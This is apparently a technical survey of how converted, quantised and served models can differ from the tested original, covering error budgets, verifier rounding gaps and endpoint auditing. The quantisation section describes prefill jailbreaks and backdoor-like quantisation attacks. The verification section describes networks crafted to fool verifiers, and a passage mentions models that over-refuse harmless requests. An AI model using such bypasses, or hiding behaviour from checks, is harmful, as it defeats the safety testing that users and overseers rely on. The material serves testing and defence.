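| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
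| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits per number, but FP16 keeps 11 significant binary digits and BF16 keeps only eight, because BF16 uses more bits to cover a wider range of magnitudes. Readers therefore can't judge whether a conversion was acceptable if they know only that the model was converted to 16 bits.

The limit also depends on the original model's score. If the trained model had scored 0.831 instead of 0.841, the same formula would allow a difference of only about 0.0009, and FP16 and the 14-bit version would also fail. A designer who stops training when the model barely passes leaves the engineers who implement it almost no margin for differences from the original.

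The BF16 version may still be accurate enough even though it fails the limit, because the limit assumes the worst case, in which errors are as large as possible and add up in the most damaging way. If BF16's errors were typically about 0.01, half the largest one, and unrelated to the original's errors, R² would fall only to about 0.838. But the error budget can't show that this version meets the requirement, so the engineers have to repeat the full verification on it, with known correct answers.

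Passing isn't quite as safe as the table suggests. The formula uses the bias, which is correct if the copy shifts every output by the same amount. But the copy could also raise outputs that are already too high and lower those that are already too low. The average of 2δe could then be as large as 2ε times the original's average absolute error, which is 0.053, about three times the bias. Using 0.053 instead of the bias lowers the limit from 0.008 to about 0.003, which makes FP16 borderline.

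Rounding errors are unlikely to align this closely with the original model's errors, so FP16 probably meets the requirement. Computing its R² on the 4,288 test examples would show whether it does on those examples. But an error budget is meant to give a guarantee without that calculation, and this one gives no guarantee for FP16.

A second model, which estimates the loads on a helicopter, has a limit of 0.015 on the largest difference. The results table marks BF16 and 14-bit integers as failing with a largest difference of 0.01, although this is below the limit. The published differences may have been rounded down, or the verdicts may be wrong. If the limit is again based on the average absolute error, it is about 0.003, and both versions fail, while FP16 and 16-bit integers, at 0.002, still pass.

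### Differences that the test inputs miss

Valot and colleagues concede that they measured the largest difference only on the test inputs and didn't prove that it holds for others. This matters for a copy because a test set designed to measure accuracy contains mostly ordinary cases, and the inputs that cause the worst rounding errors may be unusual. For example, FP16 can't hold a number above 65,504. If a rare combination of input values pushes an intermediate result past that limit, the copy may fail completely on that input after matching the original closely on thousands of others.

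The usual measures of software testing don't help much here. Programmers often check that their tests run every part of the code, but Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that almost any input uses every part of a neural network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

One remedy is to show that the difference exceeds the limit on fewer than, say, one input in 100,000, using test inputs chosen specifically for that purpose. The probability of exceeding the limit would still depend on which inputs occur in use. Valot and colleagues suggest this approach and question whether the test set specified by EASA's objective IMP-08 is suitable for verifying a copy. They leave the other remedy, a mathematical proof that covers all inputs, to future research.

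In the meantime, engineers can at least test the copy on harder inputs, such as those at the limits of each sensor's range and those that produce the largest intermediate results in the original. They don't need to know the correct answers for these inputs, because they are only comparing the copy's outputs with the original's.

### Quantised language models and refusals

An error budget is much harder to write for a language model. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and no simple formula converts a small error in the logits into a change in the refusal rate. If an error changes an early word in the response, the model may go on to give instructions that it would otherwise have refused to give.

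Many people run language models in 4-bit versions, partly because these fit on ordinary computers. The publishers of these versions often report that average benchmark scores have barely changed, but this reveals little about whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. Suppose the original model gets 700 of 1,000 benchmark questions right. If the 4-bit version gets 40 of those wrong but 40 others right, its score is still 70%, even though 8% of the results have changed. Suppose also that the original complies with 10 of 500 dangerous requests and the 4-bit version complies with 30. The number of dangerous answers has tripled, but the benchmark score is unaffected because the benchmark includes none of those requests.

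*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) concludes that quality does not reliably indicate safety in quantised models. It cites a classic paper on Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within each of several groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Comparisons of quantised models can have this problem. If better models also refuse harmful requests more reliably, quality and safety will appear closely linked across a collection of models, even though quantising any one of them could reduce its safety and leave its quality almost unchanged.

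*Silent Alarm* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that quantisation generally makes models less safe and worse at following instructions, but can also make them refuse more. It cites a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues, in which moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. It also cites a 2025 study by Lee on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, which found that 4-bit models kept much of their quality but had considerable vulnerabilities. These results don't support a general rule about whether 4-bit quantisation is safe, and a developer can't use the effect on one model to estimate the effect on another.

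A higher refusal rate isn't necessarily an improvement. Some models refuse harmless questions because of their wording, such as how to "kill" a process on a computer. If a quantised model refuses more requests of every kind, it will look safer on a test that contains only dangerous requests, although it may just have become worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Testers therefore also need harmless requests with alarming wording.

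Even if a model's refusals clearly change after quantisation rounds its weights, any other disturbance of similar size might have had the same effect. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares quantisation with matched perturbations as a control. If random changes of the same size weaken refusals just as much, the model's safety training is fragile and a more careful rounding method may not help. If quantisation does more damage than the random changes, something about the rounding itself is harmful, and a better method could fix it.

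Prefill is a way to bypass a model's refusals by writing the first few words of its answer, such as "Sure, here is how", and letting the model continue. A copy of a model can refuse as often as the original when asked normally, yet refuse less often than the original after a prefill. A developer whose product lets users edit or begin the model's answers should test refusals with and without a prefill.

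*Silent Alarm* proposes examining a model's internal signals as well as counting its refusals. Its method compares these signals in the original and quantised models to find which aspects of a dangerous situation the two versions represent differently, and in which layers. This could reveal a weakened response to danger before it shows up in the text. But a change in internal signals matters to users only if it eventually affects what the model writes, so finding one should lead to further testing rather than replace it.

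*Q-resafe* (2025) assesses the safety risks of quantised language models and proposes a way to patch them. Patching changes the model again, so the patched version needs new tests of safety and quality.

An attacker can also use quantisation to hide harmful behaviour. Quantisation with a step of 0.01 rounds every weight between 0.025 and 0.035 to 0.03, so many different full-precision models become the same quantised model. An attacker can start with a model that behaves badly when quantised, then adjust its full-precision weights within those ranges until the full-precision version passes safety tests. Anyone who downloads and quantises it gets the harmful model. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* cites two papers on attacks that exploit quantisation, one of them on GGUF, a file format people commonly use to run language models on their own computers.

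The only reliable precaution is to test the quantised file that users will run. A developer can give it and the original model the same dangerous and harmless requests, with the same chat template and settings, and sample several answers to each. Comparing the models' answers request by request will show changes that cancel out in the totals.

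## Mathematical proofs about a network and the program that runs it

Testing a converted network covers only the inputs somebody tried. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. But the usual verifiers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, and the program on the target computes a slightly different function.

### What a verifier proves

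The property that researchers verify most often is robustness. An image classifier can change its answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to see, and an altered image that has this effect is called an adversarial example. To rule these out around a particular image x*, the verifier has to prove that

every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε gets the same class as x*.

The distance ‖x − x*‖ is often the largest change to any one pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the proof covers every image in which no pixel changes by more than 0.1. Verifiers usually work with the margin, which is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. The predicted class stays the same as long as the margin is positive.

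The proof shows only that the class stays the same, not that it is correct, and it applies to only one image. Engineers can also verify properties specific to an application. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, which must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

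A verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if everything it reports as true is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can report that an unsafe network is safe, while an incomplete one may return "unknown" for a safe network. The running time of a complete verifier can also grow exponentially with the size of the network.

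### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to get such a proof is interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network with a range. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂).

Suppose that the margin is h₂ − h₁, the input is (0.6, 0.2), and each value may change by up to 0.05.

1. x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and x₂ between 0.15 and 0.25.
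2. h₁ is smallest when x₁ is small and x₂ is large, so it lies between 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30 and 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50.
3. h₂ lies between 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70 and 0.65 + 0.25 = 0.90.
4. The margin is therefore at least 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, and at most 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60.

The margin is positive throughout, so a few additions and subtractions have proved the property for infinitely many inputs.

If each value may change by up to 0.15, the same steps give a margin between −0.20 and 1.00, so the verifier returns "unknown". The property is still true. Neither neuron reaches zero in this region, so the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.10. Interval bound propagation misses this because it combines the worst values of h₁ and h₂, although both depend on the same x₁. More elaborate verifiers carry formulas through the network instead of ranges, so that x₁ cancels, or split the region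 into smaller pieces and check each one.

The verifier runs on a computer too, so it has to round its own results. Carefully written verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact value stays inside the range.

### Two problems that look like one

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two verification problems:

- The margin, computed with exact real numbers, is never negative for any input in the region.
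- The margin is never negative in any output that the deployed program can produce, for any input in the region that the computer can represent.

The second problem must refer to "any output" because a program that adds numbers in a varying order can give several outputs for one input. A verifier is theoretically sound if it is sound for the first problem, and practically sound if it is sound for the second.

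Szász and colleagues prove that the first kind of soundness doesn't guarantee the second, and a sum of three numbers is enough to show why. In the 32-bit format, the next number after 2^24 is 2^24 + 2. If a verifier computes

(1 + 1) + 2^24,

every step is exact, so its lower and upper bounds are both 2^24 + 2. If the deployed program computes

(2^24 + 1) + 1,

it loses each 1 to rounding and returns 2^24, which is outside the verifier's range. More precise arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because the exact answer is also 2^24 + 2.

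The bounds hold if the program adds in the same order as the verifier and uses the same number format. At each addition, the program rounds a sum of two numbers that lie within the verifier's ranges. The result can't be below the verifier's lower bound, which is the smallest possible sum rounded down, or above its upper bound. The same argument applies to each later addition, up to the output. A proof by interval bound propagation therefore carries over to a deployed program if the program's order of addition and precision are known and fixed, and the verifier uses the same ones.

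If the order of addition can vary, a verifier could look for the order that gives the lowest total and use that total as the lower bound. There is no simple rule for finding it. Adding the largest numbers first can lose the small ones to rounding, but Szász and colleagues show that it doesn't always give the lowest total. With 2^24 and three copies of 1.25, adding the largest first gives 2^24 + 6, because the computer rounds up each time, while adding the smallest first gives 2^24 + 4. They suspect that finding the lowest total is NP-hard in general, which would make it impractical for long sums, but they haven't proved it.

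### One set of weights, two accuracies

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues made five altered copies of a published network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. The copies behave differently depending on the computing environment. With the same weights and images, a copy classifies 98.11% of the test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others.

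Two of the copies react to precision, and the other three react to the order of additions. Those three are increasingly hard for a verifier to catch. Szász and colleagues ran them in eight environments, which combined two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), an ordinary processor (CPU) or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images.

| Altered copy | Where it scores 98.11% | Where it scores 0.11% | Verifier configurations that caught it |
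|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, first copy | 64-bit | 32-bit | 0 of 9 |
| Precision, second copy | 32-bit | 64-bit | 0 of 1 |
| Order, easiest | 3 of 8 environments | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 (Flux, GPU, one image per batch) | 4 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 8 of 8 | None | 0 of 10 |

With PyTorch on a GPU, the easiest order-dependent copy scores 0.11% when it receives one image at a time and 98.11% when it receives ten. A tester who ran the images in batches of ten would not discover that the copy misclassifies nearly every image a user sends singly.

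Each verifier examined the first 100 test images and counted as catching a copy only if it certified none of the images as robust. According to Szász and colleagues, the four configurations that caught the harder order-dependent copy were lucky. Their ranges may have been wide enough to include the bad output, or they may have happened to add numbers in a different order.

One false certificate is enough to show that a theoretically sound verifier guarantees nothing about a deployed program. But the experiment can't show how often certificates are false, because its networks were built to produce false ones.

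The verifiers' misses are also less serious than they look in the table. The nine configurations that missed the first precision-dependent copy all used 64-bit arithmetic, while the copy misbehaves only in 32-bit. The one 32-bit configuration missed a copy that misbehaves only in 64-bit. In each case, a certificate limited to the verifier's own precision would not have covered the environment where the copy fails. The hardest order-dependent copy never misbehaved in any of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because it is very hard to list all the orders that a complex system might use. That demand is fair if the certificate is supposed to hold on any computer, but too strict if the certificate names one environment and the order there is known.

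The missing condition matters most when a company doesn't trust the developer of a network it wants to use. The company might accept the network because a verifier has certified it, but a developer who knows the company's hardware and software could build the network to behave well in the verifier's arithmetic and badly in the company's.

### How large is the risk for ordinary networks?

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found false certificates for networks that nobody had tampered with. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and chose 32 images from each dataset that the complete verifier MIPVerify had certified as robust. They then tried five implementations of convolution, the main operation in these networks, all available through PyTorch. In 82 of the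 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found an adversarial example inside a region that the verifier had certified as free of them.

| Implementation | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and it accounts for 32 of the 82 cases.

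Jia and Rinard darkened each original image until the verifier could only just certify it, then attacked the darkened version, so their failure rate of a quarter doesn't apply to ordinary certificates. For these darkened images, the smallest margin in the region is almost zero, and a tiny rounding error can make it negative. They prove that such borderline inputs exist for any continuous network that is robust somewhere and doesn't put everything in one class. An attacker who chooses the input can search for one, but a camera would rarely produce one by chance.

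Looser verifiers are less vulnerable to rounding errors. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened versions. Its bounds are too wide to certify an input with almost no margin, which leaves some room for rounding errors.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked unmodified networks on unmodified images. They looked for adversarial examples just inside the certified radius, the distance within which the predicted class supposedly can't change. On an MNIST network, up to 15% of attacks succeeded when they measured the distance in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. That measurement can be too low, and when they used a guaranteed upper limit on the distance instead, the success rates fell but stayed above zero.

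Some of these examples are inside the radius only at the 13th decimal place, an error too small to matter to most users. Both teams reject quoting a slightly smaller radius as a general solution. Jin and colleagues found that the overestimate depends on the data and the model, including the number of inputs and operations, and that they could still break some certificates after subtracting 0.1 from the radius.

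The risk that rounding error will invalidate a proof seems small when the network comes from a trusted developer, runs in 32-bit arithmetic, and receives inputs that nobody has chosen to break it. The risk grows as the arithmetic gets less precise. An error of 0.02, the size that BF16 caused in the helicopter-weight estimator, could change a class that a verifier had proved with a margin of only 0.01. A buyer should therefore ask for the smallest margin that the verifier proved, because the word "verified" alone doesn't show how much error the proof can tolerate.

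### The implementation gap

Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the verified description and the running program the "implementation gap". Most verifiers read a network from an ONNX file, and most published work implicitly assumes that the guarantee also covers the program that runs the network. The file doesn't record the order of operations. The software that executes it may also merge layers, use different convolution algorithms depending on the workload, or call mathematical libraries that round differently. Any of these can change after verification, even if the model doesn't.

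A verifier that reasons about exact numbers may also make a network look worse than it is, by reporting a counterexample that doesn't occur in the floating-point program. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, this has happened on benchmarks from the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Engineers should therefore run every reported counterexample on the target system before they reject a network.

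Cordeiro and colleagues cite accuracy differences between platforms of 2.9% and 6% to show that the gap matters. These figures are poor estimates of the effect on a verified network because neither isolates the difference caused by running the same trained network in two environments. The 2.9% comes from repeating a training run on different platforms, and the 6% includes camera noise and image processing.

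### Certificates based on random noise

Randomised smoothing produces certificates in a different way. Instead of calculating bounds through the network, it adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and takes the majority class. If a large enough share of the copies get the same class, a theorem guarantees that a small change to the input can't alter the majority. The certified radius is

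σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of copies in the majority class, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. Nobody can try every possible noise value, so testers typically use 100,000 samples and replace p with a cautious lower estimate.

Here too, the proof assumes exact arithmetic. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed a tiny classifier whose input is a single number. Around the input 210/255, with σ = 0.5, it assigned all the noisy copies to the same class. The cautious estimate of p was about 99.4%, which gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.52 = 1.26. But at the input 0, which is about 0.8 away and so within that radius, the class got 46% of the votes and lost the majority.

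The theorem relies on two nearby inputs producing largely the same range of values once noise is added, so the votes at one also give information about the other. In floating-point arithmetic, an input plus noise can only equal certain representable numbers, which depend on the input. With thousands of pixels, the noisy versions of two similar images may have hardly any values in common. Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, all of which had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

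They also developed a version of the method that stays sound in floating-point arithmetic. It adds almost no computation for images, so there is no good reason to use the original version on images. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, the two versions gave very similar certificates, so the flaw probably made little difference in past experiments. They point out that failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists, and that a dishonest company could exploit the flaw to pass a robustness test.

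Once the noise is handled correctly, smoothing avoids much of the implementation gap, because it relies on counts of the program's own answers and makes no assumptions about the order of additions inside the network. The theorem holds even if the program's answers are random, as long as they don't depend on earlier inputs or outputs. The certificate still applies only to the program whose answers were counted, so moving to other hardware requires a new count.

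### Ways to close the gap

Fixed-point arithmetic stores numbers as integers, as quantisation does, so the order of addition does not change the result, provided that no total exceeds the range of its format. A verifier still has to account for rounding when the program rescales a result, but Szász and colleagues note that this error has a known limit, which makes practically sound verification possible.

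Jia and Rinard describe a variant that keeps floating-point hardware. The developers restrict the weights and intermediate values so that every exact sum is a multiple of a fixed step, such as 0.01. If no implementation's error can exceed 0.001, rounding each sum to the nearest 0.01 gives the exact result in every implementation. The step must be more than twice the largest possible error.

Either way, the restricted network needs its own accuracy tests and its own proof. It may also need a different verifier, because mainstream verifiers represent values as real numbers. Using a restricted network is probably the best option for a small network in an embedded device, since such devices often use integers anyway.

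Another option is to verify the network using the deployed program's exact order of operations and precision. This needs a deterministic program, such as one with the batch-invariant kernels described earlier, and a verifier that reproduces each of the program's additions. The proof may no longer hold if someone updates a library, changes the GPU or replaces a kernel. In principle, a general software verifier could analyse the low-level code, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that existing ones struggle with the size and complexity of neural network code. Jia and Rinard propose, more modestly, that verifiers should specify which implementations their results cover. This would take little effort, and it would have prevented a reader from applying a 64-bit certificate to a 32-bit program.

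A verifier could also widen its bounds enough to cover every order. A standard result in numerical analysis is that the error in a sum of n numbers, added in any order, is at most about

(n − 1) × u × (the sum of their absolute values),

where u is 2^−24 in 32-bit arithmetic. In the earlier example with 2^24, 1 and 1, this allows an error of about 2, just enough to include the result that the verifier missed. For 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, it is about 0.006, which many margins could absorb in one layer, though the errors build up over many layers. If the program keeps its running totals in BF16, u is 2^−8 and the allowance is about 390, more than the sum itself could ever be. The formula also covers only plain sums, so the Winograd method would need a separate analysis.

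Jin and colleagues propose calculating the certified radius with interval arithmetic that rounds outwards. This is a sound remedy when the verifier's own rounding has made the radius too large. It doesn't by itself cover a deployed program that adds numbers in a different order, for the reason Szász and colleagues give.

Verifiers can also contain programming errors, so some now produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) outlines a way to make such proofs smaller by reasoning about a simplified network, though this work is at an early stage. Even a correctly checked proof applies only to the network the verifier was given, so it does not close the gap between that network and the program that runs it.

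### TorchLean

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) designed *TorchLean* so that a developer only has to define a network once. The system is built in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. It can evaluate the network's definition with exact real numbers, a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, or intervals. A network written this way needs no export step, where a second program might interpret padding or operations differently from the first. TorchLean accepts results from outside verifiers only after Lean has checked them against the same definition.

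The demonstrations are small. A simple digit classifier labeled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean's checker certified 318 as robust. On 30 cases from a standard MNIST benchmark, TorchLean's own methods proved at most six, while an outside solver reported 13.

Running the network in the bit-by-bit model is also extremely slow. In one experiment, part of the search for a safe controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long. TorchLean can use GPU kernels for speed, but these are outside the proof, so the user has to assume or test that each kernel agrees with the formal definition, including its rounding and the order of its additions. George and colleagues acknowledge this and say they deliberately chose to make such assumptions explicit. For a model that runs on GPUs, engineers therefore get a precise list of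 what they still have to check about the kernels, but no proof that the kernels comply.

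## Checking that the model being served is the model that was tested

Most users of large language models reach them over the internet and usually see only a model's name and its output. A test result applies to them only if that name still refers to the system the testers used.

### What a model name leaves open

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, note that a model name can refer to a family of models, such as DeepSeek, a variant within the family, such as a dated release, or a checkpoint, meaning one exact set of weights. Li and colleagues work for a company that passes requests on to other providers. At the end of 2025 the company listed 29 providers, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Services under the same model name differed in speed, in the length of text they accepted and in how they reported errors. These measurements don't show whether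 the services all ran the same weights.

Version pinning means requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of a general name, because the provider may point the general name at newer weights at any time. Pinning guards against cases like Mythos Preview, where AISI tested two checkpoints under one name. It also suits customers who have already tested their product with an older model. Li and colleagues suggest this is one reason old versions stay in use after new ones appear. However, things other than the weights can also change.

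| What can differ | Example | Does pinning a version fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The developer replaces the weights with a later set | Yes, if the provider keeps to it |
| Number format | A provider runs a 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model | Only if the version name specifies the format |
| Software and hardware | The same weights run on two kinds of chip | No |
| Routing | A request goes to a server with another configuration | No |
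| Sampling settings | A provider penalises repeated words, or ignores the temperature a user asks for | No |
| Hidden instructions | A provider adds its own text before the user's | No |
| Filters | A second program blocks or replaces some answers | No |

Users can fix some of the other rows themselves. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, lets a user choose the provider and turn off automatic switching to another. Otherwise, even a user who has pinned the model may get a different provider's copy from one request to the next.

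### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. The company eventually found three overlapping faults in its servers and described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The first was a routing error. On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work between servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had reached a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming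 tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

Misrouting was much rarer for customers who used the same model through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A tester on Vertex AI could have found Sonnet 4 working normally.

The second fault began on 25 August, when engineers misconfigured the servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

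The third fault went back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler had converted some operations to 32-bit, so two parts of the program could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

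The workaround had been hiding another bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a compiler error made it return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. This bug could discard the most probable token, whereas the rounding differences described earlier matter only when two tokens are nearly tied.

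Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may have affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. Its engineers couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but still reversed the change there.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tries them on a small group of users first. The evaluations didn't show the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and because the company relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation.

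A benchmark could easily miss the misrouting. Suppose a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, which is an assumption, since Anthropic gives no figure. The average score would then fall by 0.16 points at first and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. A score of 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so a single run would have almost no chance of detecting the first drop and would probably miss the second. A user whose requests kept going to a wrong server would get the full 20-point drop.

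Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens and moved more operations to 32-bit arithmetic, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It added a test for unexpected characters before each release and developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also promised better tools for investigating user reports and said it would continuously run quality evaluations on the servers that customers use. The last change seems most important for the routing fault, because tests on a separate copy of the model don't pass through the customers' routing.

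Pinning Sonnet 4 would not have protected a customer from these faults, because they were in the servers. The repair also changed the service slightly under the same name. Anthropic warns that the exact method may include slightly different tokens near the cut-off for unlikely ones, and that a few users may want to readjust the cut-off.

### How much providers of one model differ

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, so many companies may sell access to the same one. Each provider serves the model at an address called an endpoint. In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced model equality testing, which checks what an endpoint is serving by comparing a sample of its text with a sample from a trusted copy of the model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that this method could already identify public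 endpoints whose behaviour deviated from the published weights.

More recent measurements suggest that such differences are common. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared providers of three open-weight models on OpenRouter. They asked each endpoint for short random strings of digits, 80 times for each of two prompts. Language models are poor at producing random numbers, and their biases, such as favouring certain digits, differ from model to model. A classifier could tell the providers apart in 14 of the 15 pairs of providers tested. In the remaining pair, both providers ran Llama 3.3 70B in 16-bit formats.

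The classifier's AUC was at least 0.67 for each of the 14 pairs, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With 80 answers from each provider, chance alone would rarely push it above about 0.6, so the differences are probably real. Their causes are less certain. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to quantisation and kernels, but the AUC was 1.00 for two providers that both advertised 8-bit copies of Mistral Nemo. Different kernels could explain that, but so could a hidden instruction or a provider that ignores the requested temperature.

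A copy can produce a different pattern of random digits without being worse at useful work. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) measured accuracy directly at 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The six endpoints that served 8-bit versions or had labels such as "Turbo" and "Fast" scored on average 5.5 points below the 16-bit reference on MATH-500 and 9 points below it on AIME 2025.

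The MATH-500 result is more informative than the AIME 2025 result, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. The paper also gives two figures for the largest gap between endpoints on AIME 2025, 12.5 points in the summary and 9.5 in the results table. The providers had labelled the six versions themselves, so the experiment shows that a customer who overlooks the word "Turbo" may get a less accurate model. It does not show that anyone hid the change, although the paper presents the comparison as a way to detect undisclosed quantisation.

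Unofficial resellers are a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues cite *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which found that about 45.8% of resellers' endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 gave answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

### Comparing an endpoint with a reference copy

Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test needs a trusted copy of the model that the auditor can run. It works as follows:

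1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint and gets one answer to each.
2. For each prompt, the auditor generates 100 answers with the trusted copy.
3. The trusted copy scores every answer by how far down its own list of likely next tokens the chosen tokens were, on average. The calculation uses logarithms, so a token in 1,000th place doesn't swamp the rest.
4. The auditor finds where the endpoint's answer ranks among the 100 reference answers to the same prompt.

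If both models are the same, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so about 10 of the 100 answers should fall in each tenth. If 30 fall in the top tenth, the endpoint is producing unusual tokens too often. A standard statistical test measures how far the ranks are from an even spread, with a threshold that should falsely flag 5% of endpoints that serve the tested model.

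Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that replace some share of the answers, then averaged the detection rate over all shares from 0 to 100%. A useless test would average about 0.05 from false alarms alone. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden instructions that remove a model's safeguards, and 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit copies. It was only 0.05 for 8-bit copies of two models and 0.13 for the third, so an endpoint that passes this test could easily be running an 8-bit copy.

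On live services, the test flagged two providers of Llama-3.2-3B in more than 95% of trials. It also avoided a mistake that model equality testing made with Mistral-7B. One provider's software left out the space at the start of every answer, which shifted all the characters by one place. Model equality testing compares characters position by position, so it flagged the provider every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, it flagged the provider in only 21% of trials.

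Both methods compare an endpoint with one reference configuration, so they may flag an honest provider for using another temperature or discouraging repetition. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to allow for such choices in *API-TAIL*. Their auditor also runs the claimed model locally, and measures how surprising each of the endpoint's answers is compared with what that model would normally write. The auditor then finds the single temperature at which the whole batch looks most typical. This adjusts for changes that affect every answer, but answers from a substitute model should still stand out individually. The auditor flags the endpoint if too many answers are more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. Mei and colleagues set the limit at between 5 and 8 answers out of 200 by running the claimed model in 16 to 19 configurations that an honest provider might use.

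When Mei and colleagues left out the configurations that penalise repetition, the test flagged the developer's own endpoint for Qwen3.8-27B in 26.9% of audits with short answers. With all the configurations included, each of the 26 endpoints they considered honest raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. They judged honesty from the providers' documentation and a short check of the temperature setting, so they can't rule out that one of the 26 was serving something else.

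The chance of detecting a substitute model depends heavily on which model it is. The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect the substitution when another model gave 10% of the answers instead of Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
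| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The last row shows why one detection rate should not be quoted for a method. The bottom two rows involve the same model name, but changing the provider was enough to take the test from usually catching the substitute to never catching it. Even when a quarter of the longer answers came from the substitute in the last row and the auditor sent 400 requests, the test caught it only 7% of the time.

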